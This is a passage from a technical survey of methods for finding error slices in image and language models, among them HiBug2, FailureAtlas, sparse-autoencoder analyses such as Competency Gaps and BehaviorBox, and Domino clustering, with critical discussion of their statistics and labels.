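A further test used artificial images. For each animal, the researchers picked two failure modes and two sets of tags on which the model had made no mistakes. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, such as "a photo of a gray bear in water", and an image generator trained further on Living17 produced 50 images for each caption. The model did worse on the images from the failure modes. This shows that the descriptions carry enough information to create new hard images, but the test compares two extremes, so it gives little information about how far accuracy falls below average. The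 bear caption also relies on the assumption that "gray" described the bear and not the water.

### HiBug2

HiBug2, originally named DebugAgent, searches the tags that GPT has given each image, one per attribute. To decide what kinds of attribute GPT should propose, Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers and sorted common errors into two groups. The first group comes from the data, such as rare cases and misleading correlations, and the comparison of image pairs is meant for these errors. The second group comes from the difficulty of the task, so the prompt depends on the task. For classification, the researchers ask GPT what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. For pose estimation, which means locating a person's joints, they ask what could hide a limb or make it hard to locate.

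The search can link errors to attributes that seemed irrelevant beforehand. For pictures of bears, one attribute recorded whether a man-made object was in view. When there was one, such as the iron fence of a zoo, BLIP, the classifier in this test, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears.

The search makes use of a simple fact: adding a tag to a set can never increase the number of matching images. Accuracy, on the other hand, can rise or fall with each added tag, so a set with ordinary accuracy may contain a smaller one with very low accuracy. HiBug2 therefore discards sets during the search only for being too small:

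1. Count the images for each tag, and drop tags with fewer than ten.
2. Join pairs of surviving sets that differ in only one tag, to get candidates that are one tag longer.
3. Count the images for each candidate, drop those with fewer than ten, and repeat up to the chosen length.
4. For the model under study, remove any set on which accuracy is higher than on a shorter set contained in it.

If only eight images show a fence at night, for example, no larger set of concepts that includes "fence" and "night" can reach ten images. Skipping such sets made the search about 115 times as fast as brute force for sets of three and 510 times as fast for sets of four. The first three steps don't involve the model, so they need to run only once per dataset. Tagging takes over 95% of the total time, about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 requests running in parallel.

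Chen and colleagues counted a set as an error slice if the model's performance on it was at least 0.2 below its overall performance, on a scale from 0 to 1. They searched for sets of three tags and tested three or four models on each task:

| Task | Images | Error slices per model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying five kinds of bear | 4,250 | 384 to 1,086 |
| Pose estimation | 7,057 | 2,053 to 11,357 |
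| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 2,481 | 2,014 to 4,808 |

Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of the slices across models. The overlap averaged 86% for detection, 73% for pose estimation and 31% for classification. They conclude that detection errors come mostly from the difficulty of the task and classification errors mostly from the data. The high overlap for detection could also come from a few images that were hard for every detector, or had wrong labels, and lowered performance on every slice that contained them.

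#### Predicting slices that the data does not contain

A model may fail on combinations of tags that have no images in the validation set. HiBug2 predicts such combinations in two ways. One replaces a tag in a known error slice with the most similar tag of the same attribute, as measured by CLIP's text embeddings. The other asks GPT to propose difficult combinations from the list of attributes, without any information about the model's errors. The table shows how far performance on the predicted slices fell below the model's overall performance.

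| Method | Classification | Pose estimation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a tag | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Asking GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

Replacing a tag worked much better for detection than for classification. But when a replacement succeeds, the original description may have been too specific. If a model fails on white cars in the rain and then on silver cars in the rain, colour may be irrelevant, and "car" with "rain" would be the better description.

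#### Repair and the user study

Chen and colleagues tested whether the slices help to improve a model by using them to choose extra training images, starting with the slices on which the model did worst. They compared this with choosing images at random and with using the slices of HiBug, the earlier version of the method. They measured accuracy for classification and average precision for the other tasks.

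| Extra training images | Classification | Pose estimation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| Chosen with HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| Chosen with HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

In classification, random images accounted for more than half of the gain. The test set had only 250 images, so HiBug2's lead over HiBug amounts to about two images. The detection result is stronger because random images barely helped there.

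In the user study, four machine learning specialists tried HiBug and HiBug2 on the bear pictures. All four preferred HiBug2 for the coherence, coverage and usefulness of its slices, and for the overall experience. If each had chosen at random, all four would have picked HiBug2 on a given criterion one time in 16. Their agreement across the four criteria adds little evidence, since the same people judged each one. The study also measured preference, not whether the participants correctly identified the model's weaknesses.

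### Why the worst set looks worse than it is

A search reports the sets with the lowest accuracy, and some of those have low accuracy only by chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of images wrong and the tags have nothing to do with its errors. A set of 30 images then contains three errors on average, but about two sets in 1,000 contain nine or more. The worst of 1,000 such sets will therefore usually have an error rate of at least 30%, three times the true rate.

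The problem is more serious with HiBug2's minimum of ten images. About 70 in 1,000 unrelated sets would contain at least three errors, which is enough for a gap of 20 points. PRIME's settings of 30 images and 30 points are much safer, because a set needs at least 12 errors to qualify, and only about 15 in a million unrelated sets would have that many.

Selection also exaggerates real weaknesses. Suppose the error rate is 15% for a class and 40% for images with some set of tags, a true gap of 25 points. With 30 images, the set passes a 30-point cutoff only if it contains at least 14 errors, which happens about 29% of the time. Whenever PRIME reports such a set, the measured gap will therefore be about 32 points or more.

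PRIME's results on unseen images are consistent with this bias. PRIME normally selects sets whose accuracy drop is at least 30 points, but its sets of three tags had an average drop of 26.8 points on new Living17 images and about 23 on Waterbirds and CelebA. If the same cutoff applied to these sets, their average drop in the search was above 30, so it shrank by more than the difference between 30 and these figures. Longer sets are especially prone to this bias because there are more of them and each matches fewer images. Searching on one part of the data and reporting error rates from another corrects for it.

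According to Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, another problem with fixed cutoffs is that error rates vary too much between kinds of input for one cutoff to suit them all. Their check, which tests whether errors become more frequent as the tagger's score rises, improved F1 by an average of 3.7% over cutoffs on the error rate. A version based on rank correlation did about equally well, and its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

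### Overlapping sets

For some of the pose estimation and detection models, HiBug2 found more error slices than there were images. This is possible because HiBug2's list for pose estimation has 46 attributes, so each image belongs to 15,180 different sets of three tags, and a few dozen difficult images can produce thousands of error slices. Some attributes also repeat each other, such as "pose" with the value "sitting" and "is sitting" with the value "yes".

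Chen and colleagues tested whether overlapping slices share a weakness. They trained a bear classifier further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, and its accuracy on that slice rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared a tag with the teddy bear slice, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that didn't. They conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs. The fall suggests that repairing slices one by one can also reduce accuracy on other slices.

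Zhang and colleagues measured the repetition on their own benchmark, where experts had already defined the failures. They ran HiBug2 with GPT-5.2, a newer model than the original used. It returned 183 single tags, 713 pairs and 2,770 sets of three. Of all these results, 36% were related to a known failure, and together they covered 71% of the 21 known failures in this part of the benchmark. That is roughly 1,320 relevant results for 15 failures, or nearly 90 for each. GH-ESD produced 102 written hypotheses, of which 74% were relevant, and covered 90% of the failures. The comparison may favour GH-ESD a little, because Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the relevance and had also helped write the hypotheses.

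Better tags would not solve the whole problem. Konforti and colleagues ran HiBug2's search with correct concept labels instead of GPT's tags on four datasets with known error slices. On average, only 20% to 60% of the ten images they checked for each known slice belonged to it. They searched all classes together because the sets within single classes were too small. This probably hurt the results on Waterbirds, where a land background makes waterbirds harder to classify but landbirds easier.

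PRIME and HiBug2 score each set by itself or against the smaller sets it contains, while PREMISE scores the list as a whole. A simple way to shorten the list is to keep the best set, remove the errors it covers, and rank the other sets by how many of the remaining errors they contain.

### Longer sets and coverage

Adding a tag can only remove matching images, so coverage never increases. The invented figures below are for a class of 5,000 images, with error rates similar to those for apes.

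| Tags | Images | Errors | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole class) | 5,000 | 700 | 14% | 100% |
| "branch" | 1,000 | 310 | 31% | 44% |
| "branch", "hang" | 300 | 132 | 44% | 19% |
| "branch", "hang", "black" | 60 | 35 | 58% | 5% |

The longest description is the most precise, but collecting training images to match it would address only 5% of the errors. "Branch" alone covers far more errors but also includes many images that the model handles well. Which is better depends on the purpose. A warning to users should probably name the narrow set if the errors are dangerous, whereas a plan for new training data may do better with the broad one. Rezaei and colleagues focused on whether the drops recur in new images and did not compare methods by coverage.

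Long sets are needed when a model fails on a combination of concepts but not on each concept alone. Konforti and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits. In the training data, 225 pictures of a pair of ones were red and only 25 were not. Their concept bottleneck models always added the red pairs of ones correctly and always got the other pairs of ones wrong. The models recognised both digits, each of which was common in other pairs, but failed to map them to the right sum in the rare combination. A description of this failure needs three parts: a one on the left, a one on the right, and no red. HiBug2's yes/no attributes could express the last part, but PRIME's failure modes list only tags that are present, so they could express it only if the tagger had a tag for it.

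Their own method, CB-SLICE, avoids trying every combination of concepts. It changes one predicted concept at a time, measures how much the model's answer shifts, and keeps the ten most influential concepts for each class. It then clusters the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts. CB-SLICE scored 78% to 100% in the test where HiBug2's search scored 20% to 60%. It needs a concept bottleneck model and correct concept labels for the data.

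### When the program can make its own inputs

A fixed dataset has few or no images of rare combinations. *FailureAtlas* avoids this problem by studying image generators, which can produce as many pictures of a combination as the search needs. It combines 758 objects with up to two of its 437 attributes, which gives about 7.36 million possible requests. For each request it tries, the program generates 25 pictures and records a failure if fewer than 80% of the tagger's answers match the request.

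The search saves work by skipping all extensions of a request that has already failed. If the generator cannot draw "a screwdriver", for example, the search does not try "a rusty screwdriver". The researchers concede that an extra word sometimes helps, so that "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry", but they consider such cases rare. The rule also keeps the results minimal, since no reported request contains a shorter one that failed.

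For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, the search tried 439,467 requests and found 247,430 failures:

| Request | Tried | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 162 | 21.3% |
| Object and one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84.1% |
| Object and two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44.0% |

The share falls in the last row because the program had already excluded most of the difficult combinations. Only 4.2% of the possible requests with two attributes remained.

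A small network also learns from the results so far which requests are most likely to fail, and the search tries those first. This roughly doubled how fast the search found failures. Among requests with two attributes, it found the first 10,000 failures in about 12,500 attempts. Even so, the full search required about 11 million pictures.

The number of failures depends heavily on the cutoff and the tagger. A generator that draws an object correctly 85% of the time would still score below 80% in about one in six tests of 25 pictures. The tagger agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes, so some of the attribute failures are probably tagging mistakes. Individual failures are easier to verify. The newer SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when asked for a paper helicopter, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew red tomatoes when asked for pink ones, although it could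 draw purple ones.

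## Using concepts from inside a language model

The methods in the last two sections start from a concept list written by a person or another model. A sparse autoencoder instead derives a dictionary of features from a language model's internal activity, and another model writes a short text label for each feature. An analyst can then look for features that are active on the inputs the model gets wrong.

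### From internal activity to labelled features

While a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises, a model represents more features than a layer has numbers, so the features overlap and each number helps represent many of them.

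A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, almost all of it zeros. The one that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use for the model Gemma-2-9b turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384. An encoder computes the long list *f* from the original list *x*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

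ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to *x* while typically more than 99% of *f* stays at zero. The network therefore represents each token with a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a *feature*, and its value on a token is its *activation*. No one specifies in advance what the features should mean.

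To label a feature, a program collects passages that activate it and asks a language model what they have in common. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a mathematics feature, which is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and a typing-error feature, which is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Dictionaries usually contain between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so people can check only a small sample of the labels.

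### Competency Gaps: an activation-weighted score

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use such dictionaries to break down benchmark scores. Their method, Competency Gaps, first computes how strongly each question *i* activates a feature *c*, averaged over the question's tokens:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j \text{SAE}(x_{i,j},\, c)$$

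Here $|x_i|$ is the number of tokens, so long questions do not count for more merely because they are long. The model's score on the feature is then an average of its scores on the questions, $m_i$, weighted by these activations:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}}{\sum_i \tilde{s}_{c,i}}$$

Suppose a benchmark has three questions with activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the model scores 0, 1 and 1 on them. Its score on the feature is

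$$\frac{0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1}{0.8 + 0.2 + 0} = 0.2$$

The model answered two of the three questions correctly, but it failed the one that activates the feature most. The third question doesn't activate the feature, so it has no influence on the score. If the other two counted equally, the score would be 0.5. Weighting takes into account how strongly each question activates the feature, but a few questions with high activations can determine the score.

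The method combines benchmarks by averaging the scores, with equal weight, from all benchmarks in which the feature is active. This prevents a large benchmark from dominating, but it gives a lot of weight to benchmarks in which the feature hardly occurs. If a second benchmark contains one question that faintly activates the feature, and the model answers it correctly, the score there is 1 and the combined score rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

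Competency Gaps also measures how strongly a benchmark activates each feature compared with the average feature. This can reveal topics the benchmark leaves out, where a model's failures would go unnoticed. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, pairs of rarely active features suggested that questions about the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis were missing. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that the benchmark had no questions about either event.

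### Weak concepts in five models

Bohacek and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The main results cover Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks. Its best features included looping through sequences in code and "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". Among the worst were these:

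- "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests"
- "Historical date and time period formatting"
- "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions"
- "Code examples and explanations of palindrome checking algorithms"
- "Mathematical addition operator in calculations"

Time-related words were also among the worst features for Qwen3-4B.

The researchers interpret the low scores for refusal and high scores for helpfulness as a bias toward sycophancy. But none of the ten benchmarks was designed to test whether a model refuses improper requests. A low score means only that Llama tended to fail questions on which the refusal feature was active. It may have declined to answer some sensitive questions about social groups, for example, or those questions may have been hard. Similarly, a low score on the palindrome feature doesn't show that Llama cannot recognise palindromes,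 because showing that would require a test with palindromes. The paper also finds that these benchmarks rarely activate features about refusals and the assistant's own limits, so the scores for those features rest on little data.

The researchers ran one such follow-up test. Qwen3-4B had a low score on the feature "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic question about two people and asked it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. This difference is suggestive, but its two-sided p-value by Fisher's exact test is about 0.07. The test also had no version with names like John and Peter, so it can't distinguish an effect of foreign names from an effect of names in general.

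### Stability tests and the number of gaps

To test stability, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. For Llama, the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.014. They also removed the 100 questions most closely associated with the 100 best features, which lowered the median score by 0.6%. Doing the same for the worst features raised it by 1.3%. The second test's outcome is almost inevitable, because removing questions that a model tends to get right lowers its scores whatever the features mean. Neither test changes the dictionary or the labels, so neither would detect a mislabeled feature.

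In a third test, Bohacek and colleagues did change the dictionary. They analysed Llama's answers with the activity and dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, which has about a third as many features. The distribution of scores and the themes were similar. For example, Llama's weak feature "Explaining time requirements and duration" corresponded to Gemma's "Dates and numeric sequences". The researchers describe the agreement as thematic, not feature by feature. It suggests that the method can be used on models whose internal activity is not available, but the features then come from a second model used as an external tagger, not from inside the model under study.

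The paper also compares its results with AutoDetect's, an earlier system in which language models write and grade test questions for 116 skills. AutoDetect found Llama weak in 43 of them, and Competency Gaps agreed on 42. But Competency Gaps also reported gaps in all 73 other skills. Because it flagged 115 of the 116 skills, it would have agreed with almost any list of weaknesses.

So many skills count as weak because more than 8,000 features are gaps for Llama, and more than 10,000 of about 16,000 are gaps for Gemma. A feature is defined as a gap only if its combined score is close to zero, which means that the model failed nearly every question that activated it. For thousands of features, that is probably because only a few questions activated them. The tables for three of the other models include only features that are active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions. Anyone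 using the method should set a similar minimum.

### Relevance, difficulty and missing concepts

Most features have little to do with most benchmarks. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each feature's activation could plausibly help or hurt accuracy on each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of features that Gemini labeled relevant.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
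|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | factual questions | 53.1 | 30.7 |
| AGI Eval | exam questions | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| Vectara | accurate summaries | 44.3 | 34.5 |
| Social IQA | social situations | 22.6 | 20.9 |
| BBQ | social bias | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| LogicBench | logical reasoning | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| CROWS Pairs | stereotypes | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 11.8 | 9.8 |
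| WinoGrande | what a pronoun refers to | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The researchers nevertheless used all the features for the main results, because they did not want a filter to bias the overall statistics. That is reasonable for describing a distribution, but the filtered version makes more sense for a list of weaknesses, since an irrelevant feature can get a low score by chance. The relevance judgments depend on the labels, though, so a wrong label can make the filter remove a useful feature or keep a useless one.

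A relevant feature may also score low because it appears in hard questions. For example, a feature for fractions that is active mostly in the hardest competition problems will score low even if the model handles fractions perfectly. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work. One remedy is to compare questions of similar difficulty with and without the feature, as the earlier tables for single words compared inputs of similar length.

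Like any method that uses a fixed list of concepts, this one cannot find a weakness in a concept missing from its dictionary. A concept may be missing because the model doesn't represent it, which may be why the model fails on it. The dictionary may also lack a concept that the model does represent. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats the autoencoder's training data as a separate bottleneck and notes that specialised sampling makes rare concepts easier to recover.

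*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes a newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, in which one copy of the model turns an internal state into text without using a fixed dictionary, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that text. An analyst who used these texts to describe errors would still have to group them before computing an error rate.

### Relating features to a classifier's errors

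The link between features and errors is more direct in a text classifier. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present a tool called SAEfarer in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They demonstrate it on a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The model's layers use 768 numbers per token. From these, they built a dictionary of 6,144 features, exactly eight of which are active on each token.

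SAEfarer counts an article as having a feature if at least one token activates it. For each feature, it tabulates the predicted and correct classes of these articles. The user can then rank features by their overall error rate or by one kind of error, such as science articles that the model labels as business. In the example with activations of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, this rule would give an error rate of 50%, since one of the two active inputs is wrong, whereas Competency Gaps would give a weighted error rate of 80%. SAEfarer's rule is easier to explain and defines an ordinary slice, but it counts weak activations as much as strong ones. As with single words, rare features can reach the top of the ranking with very few errors, so it helps that SAEfarer shows how common each feature is.

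Five doctoral students who work on interpretability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They found the rankings helpful, but some saw features with high error rates where the model's confusion seemed reasonable. The tool showed only the words around the strongest activation, so the students could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong label. Some features had no clear meaning, or did not respond as expected when the students entered their own examples. The pilot did not test whether the students identified the model's weaknesses correctly.

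A feature dictionary can also come from outside the model under study. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) splits the reasoning that models write before answering into passages of up to 400 words, converts them into embeddings with a separate model, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. GPT-4o labels each feature from ten passages that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it. The paper then reports how much accuracy differs with and without each feature and how common the feature is, which correspond to the error-rate gap and the size of a slice. Bohacek and colleagues chose not to use outside embeddings because a weakness found that way may not reflect anything the model represents.

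### BehaviorBox: words in context on which two models differ

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, use a dictionary to compare two language models. A continuation of a text is often neither right nor wrong, so BehaviorBox asks which model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. It works as follows:

1. Represent each word in its context by 768 numbers from a separate embedding model.
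2. Add the probabilities that the two language models gave the word, scaled up so that they make up 70% of the combined list's magnitude.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these lists of 770 numbers.
4. For each feature, take up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. Keep the feature if the median difference in probability exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's.
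5. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the group, then check the label or reject the group as incoherent.

Without the scaling in step 2, the two probabilities would have little influence on the features. The resulting descriptions can be very specific, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements.

The study applied the method to about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, comparing Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The chat version of Llama's 7-billion-parameter model was clearly worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9. But it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two, many of them related to conversation and storytelling. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost the same perplexity, but these comparisons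 produced the most features.

These groups come from the same words the autoencoder was trained on, and the probabilities helped to form them, so large differences within a group are partly a product of the method. Tjuatja and Neubig therefore tested whether the features also predict what the models write. They chose eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", and counted them in 500 new texts from each of the two 13-billion-parameter models. For six of the eight, the expected model used the string significantly more often, which is good evidence that many of the differences are real. But some have little practical interest. Differences in tabs and double spaces, for instance, may reflect how each model splits text into tokens, and Tjuatja and Neubig warn that such differences add noise.

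### Does a feature track a concept or only certain words?

Labelling a feature "logical reasoning" suggests that it responds to meaning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features do, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. Earlier studies had taken such differences as evidence that a feature represents reasoning.

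The researchers then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. If a feature represents reasoning, adding "wait" or "therefore" to a text without reasoning should hardly affect it. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, depending on the combination. Both extremes occurred at layer 22 on mathematical problems, where 90 of the 100 features responded in Gemma-3-4B and 45 in Gemma-3-12B.

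For each remaining feature, Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what activated it and wrote two kinds of possible counterexamples to the "reasoning" label. The first were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and the second were paraphrases of reasoning that kept the argument but should not activate it. A text of the first kind counted as a counterexample if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts, and one of the second kind if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

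Ma and colleagues suggest that requiring sparsity contributes to the problem. Suppose reasoning text produces a signal of size 1 for a recurring word such as "wait", and another signal of the same total size for the argument. Because people can phrase an argument in many ways, its signal is spread over 400 directions, each with a typical size of 1/√400 = 0.05. In the paper's simplified model, the sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every feature and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.1, the word's feature keeps a value of 0.9, while about 95% of the argument's features are set to zero.

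The results don't show that models lack internal representations of reasoning. The researchers point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, and the test requires a single feature to track it. The definition is also strict, and Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment. The range of 45% to 90% includes small effects and is based on each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting words. Features for more concrete concepts might do better.

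An error description might say that the model fails when it has to reason, when it actually fails on texts containing *let's break down*. The error rate would be correct, but developers would look for the wrong remedy. Inserting words is a quick way to check for this, since finding and testing 100 features took about an hour on one graphics processor.

### Is the label right?

Even when a feature tracks a concept, its label may name a different one. The usual way to check a label is to give it to a second model, along with some text, and have that model predict where the feature is active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the version used at Anthropic, which scores the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

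*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses different articles for writing the feature labels and for testing them. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each test the labels the other wrote. Some test passages activate a similar feature but not the one in question, so a label that is only roughly right should do worse on them.

Many published scores come from easier tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In these tests, a model sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. The passages that activate the feature are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that never looks at the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, meaning the average of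 its accuracy on passages that activate the feature and on those that don't. The language models that did read the labels scored 0.838. (Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked.)

In the few cases where the shortcut and the right answer disagreed, the language models rarely followed the shortcut. In a fairer test, which used passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. So the labels carry information, but a high score means little unless we know how well a rule that ignores the label would score.

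A correct label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labelled by human experts. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. For example, 101 features were labelled "plural nouns", though the experts' notes describe some of these as specific to algebra or to scientific texts. A report that a model fails on "plural nouns" would therefore leave out the part of the description that matters. Competency Gaps uses features from a single layer, where labels may overlap less, because these 101 features came from two models and 18 layers. McCann proposes testing whether a label can distinguish texts that activate its feature from texts that activate a similar one.

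DECODE, a tool from Kim and colleagues, helps researchers sort bad labels by cause. A label may miss a pattern in spelling or context, in which case a better label solves the problem. In other cases the problem may be the feature itself, either because it has no coherent pattern or because it and another feature divide one concept arbitrarily. In one pair that the tool selected for inspection, both features responded to tokens beginning with "sta". Arbitrary splits can hide a weakness, just as synonyms on a concept list can. DECODE has three models label every feature and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, though the researchers note that the models may share biases.

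### Different dictionaries from the same model

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same data doesn't produce the same dictionary of features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features recurred when training started from different random numbers, so a weak feature from one dictionary may have no counterpart in the next. Another study it cites found that random features did as well as trained ones on several standard tests, including label scores.

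Ideally, an analyst would choose the better dictionary, but Chanin's own study shows how hard that is. It examined six quality measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, in three ways:

- Repeating each measure five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the result varied.
- Following the measures while autoencoders trained, when quality should improve.
- Applying three kinds of measure to artificial data with 16,384 known features, where the true quality can be calculated.

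Two of the measures, which turn features off and record how this affects simple classifiers, failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, and one gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable measure tests whether a simple classifier can recognise concepts from a few features. It uses 113 datasets, up from five in an older version.

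Label scores averaged 0.839 and were fairly repeatable. Chanin calculates that a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be chance, but could not check the scores against the truth because the artificial features have no meaning in words. When the autoencoders were very different, the measures broadly agreed on which was better, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For similar autoencoders, the correlation fell to 0.08, and on several measures the autoencoder that scored better changed with the random numbers used in training. These training tests used only one language model, Gemma 2 2B.

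The measures cannot reliably show which of two similar dictionaries is better, so it is safer to run the error analysis with both and see which weaknesses appear each time. The comparison has to be based on the inputs that activate the features, because two features can share a label but respond to different texts.

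## Comparing word and concept descriptions with clusters

The methods in the previous sections begin with words, concepts or features and then count errors. Cluster-first methods form groups first and name them last. Chen and colleagues call the two orders "tag-then-slice" and "slice-then-tag". Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, is the usual cluster-first baseline in later papers.

### How Domino works

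Domino first converts each input into an embedding, using CLIP or a similar model. Clustering these embeddings alone would group similar images whether or not the model being tested got them right. Appending each image's loss to its embedding often fails too, probably because one number has little weight among hundreds.

Domino therefore uses a mixture model, in which each cluster has its own typical embedding, its own mix of correct classes and its own mix of predicted classes. For an image with embedding *z*, correct class *y* and predicted class $\hat y$, the weight of cluster *j* is

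$$w_j = P(j)\; P(z \mid j)\; \big[P(y \mid j)\, P(\hat y \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

The probability that the image belongs to cluster *j* is $w_j$ divided by the sum of the weights for all clusters. The program alternates between computing these probabilities and updating the clusters.

The exponent γ determines how much the errors count. Suppose two clusters of equal size contain only pictures of birds, and the model recognises 90% of the birds in cluster A but only 20% of those in cluster B. The model misses another bird, whose embedding fits A three times as well as B. With γ = 0, the bird has a 25% chance of belonging to B. With γ = 1, the chance is 0.8/(0.3 + 0.8) = 73%, and with γ = 10, the value in the paper, it is almost 100%. In practice γ = 10 is less extreme, because the fit of a 128-number embedding to two clusters usually differs by far more than a factor of three. Eyuboglu and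 colleagues advise lowering γ if the clusters seem incoherent and raising it if they contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those in which the predicted classes differ most from the correct ones. To name a cluster, it averages the cluster's image embeddings, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best match for a cluster of birds would usually be a phrase about birds. For ImageNet, the phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, Domino chose from nearly 160,000 doctors' reports.

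### How often Domino finds a planted slice

To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model trained on it, and at least one known slice on which the model did badly. They made some slices rare, tied others to a misleading correlation, and gave others wrong labels. Domino identified these slices in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

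On natural images, they also checked where the slice's name, or a synonym, came in Domino's ranking of phrases:

| Type of slice | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Misleading correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

This is far better than chance, given thousands of phrases to choose from. But the right name was missing from the top ten in nearly half the cases, and a user who doesn't know the answer still has to choose among the ten. The planted slices were also easy to name, because they came from existing classes and attributes.

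The 36% may understate how often Domino finds a real weakness, because a trained model can have weaknesses besides the planted one, and finding those doesn't count as a success. The researchers therefore also ran tests with simulated predictions, in which the errors outside the planted slice were random.

Further experiments varied one step at a time. On natural images with trained models, CLIP embeddings did no better than those of BiT, a model trained only on images. Both beat the internal activity of the classifier under study by nearly 15 points on the ten-image measure used for LADDER and GH-ESD. Clusters can therefore sometimes be found without an embedding space shared with text, although naming them requires one.

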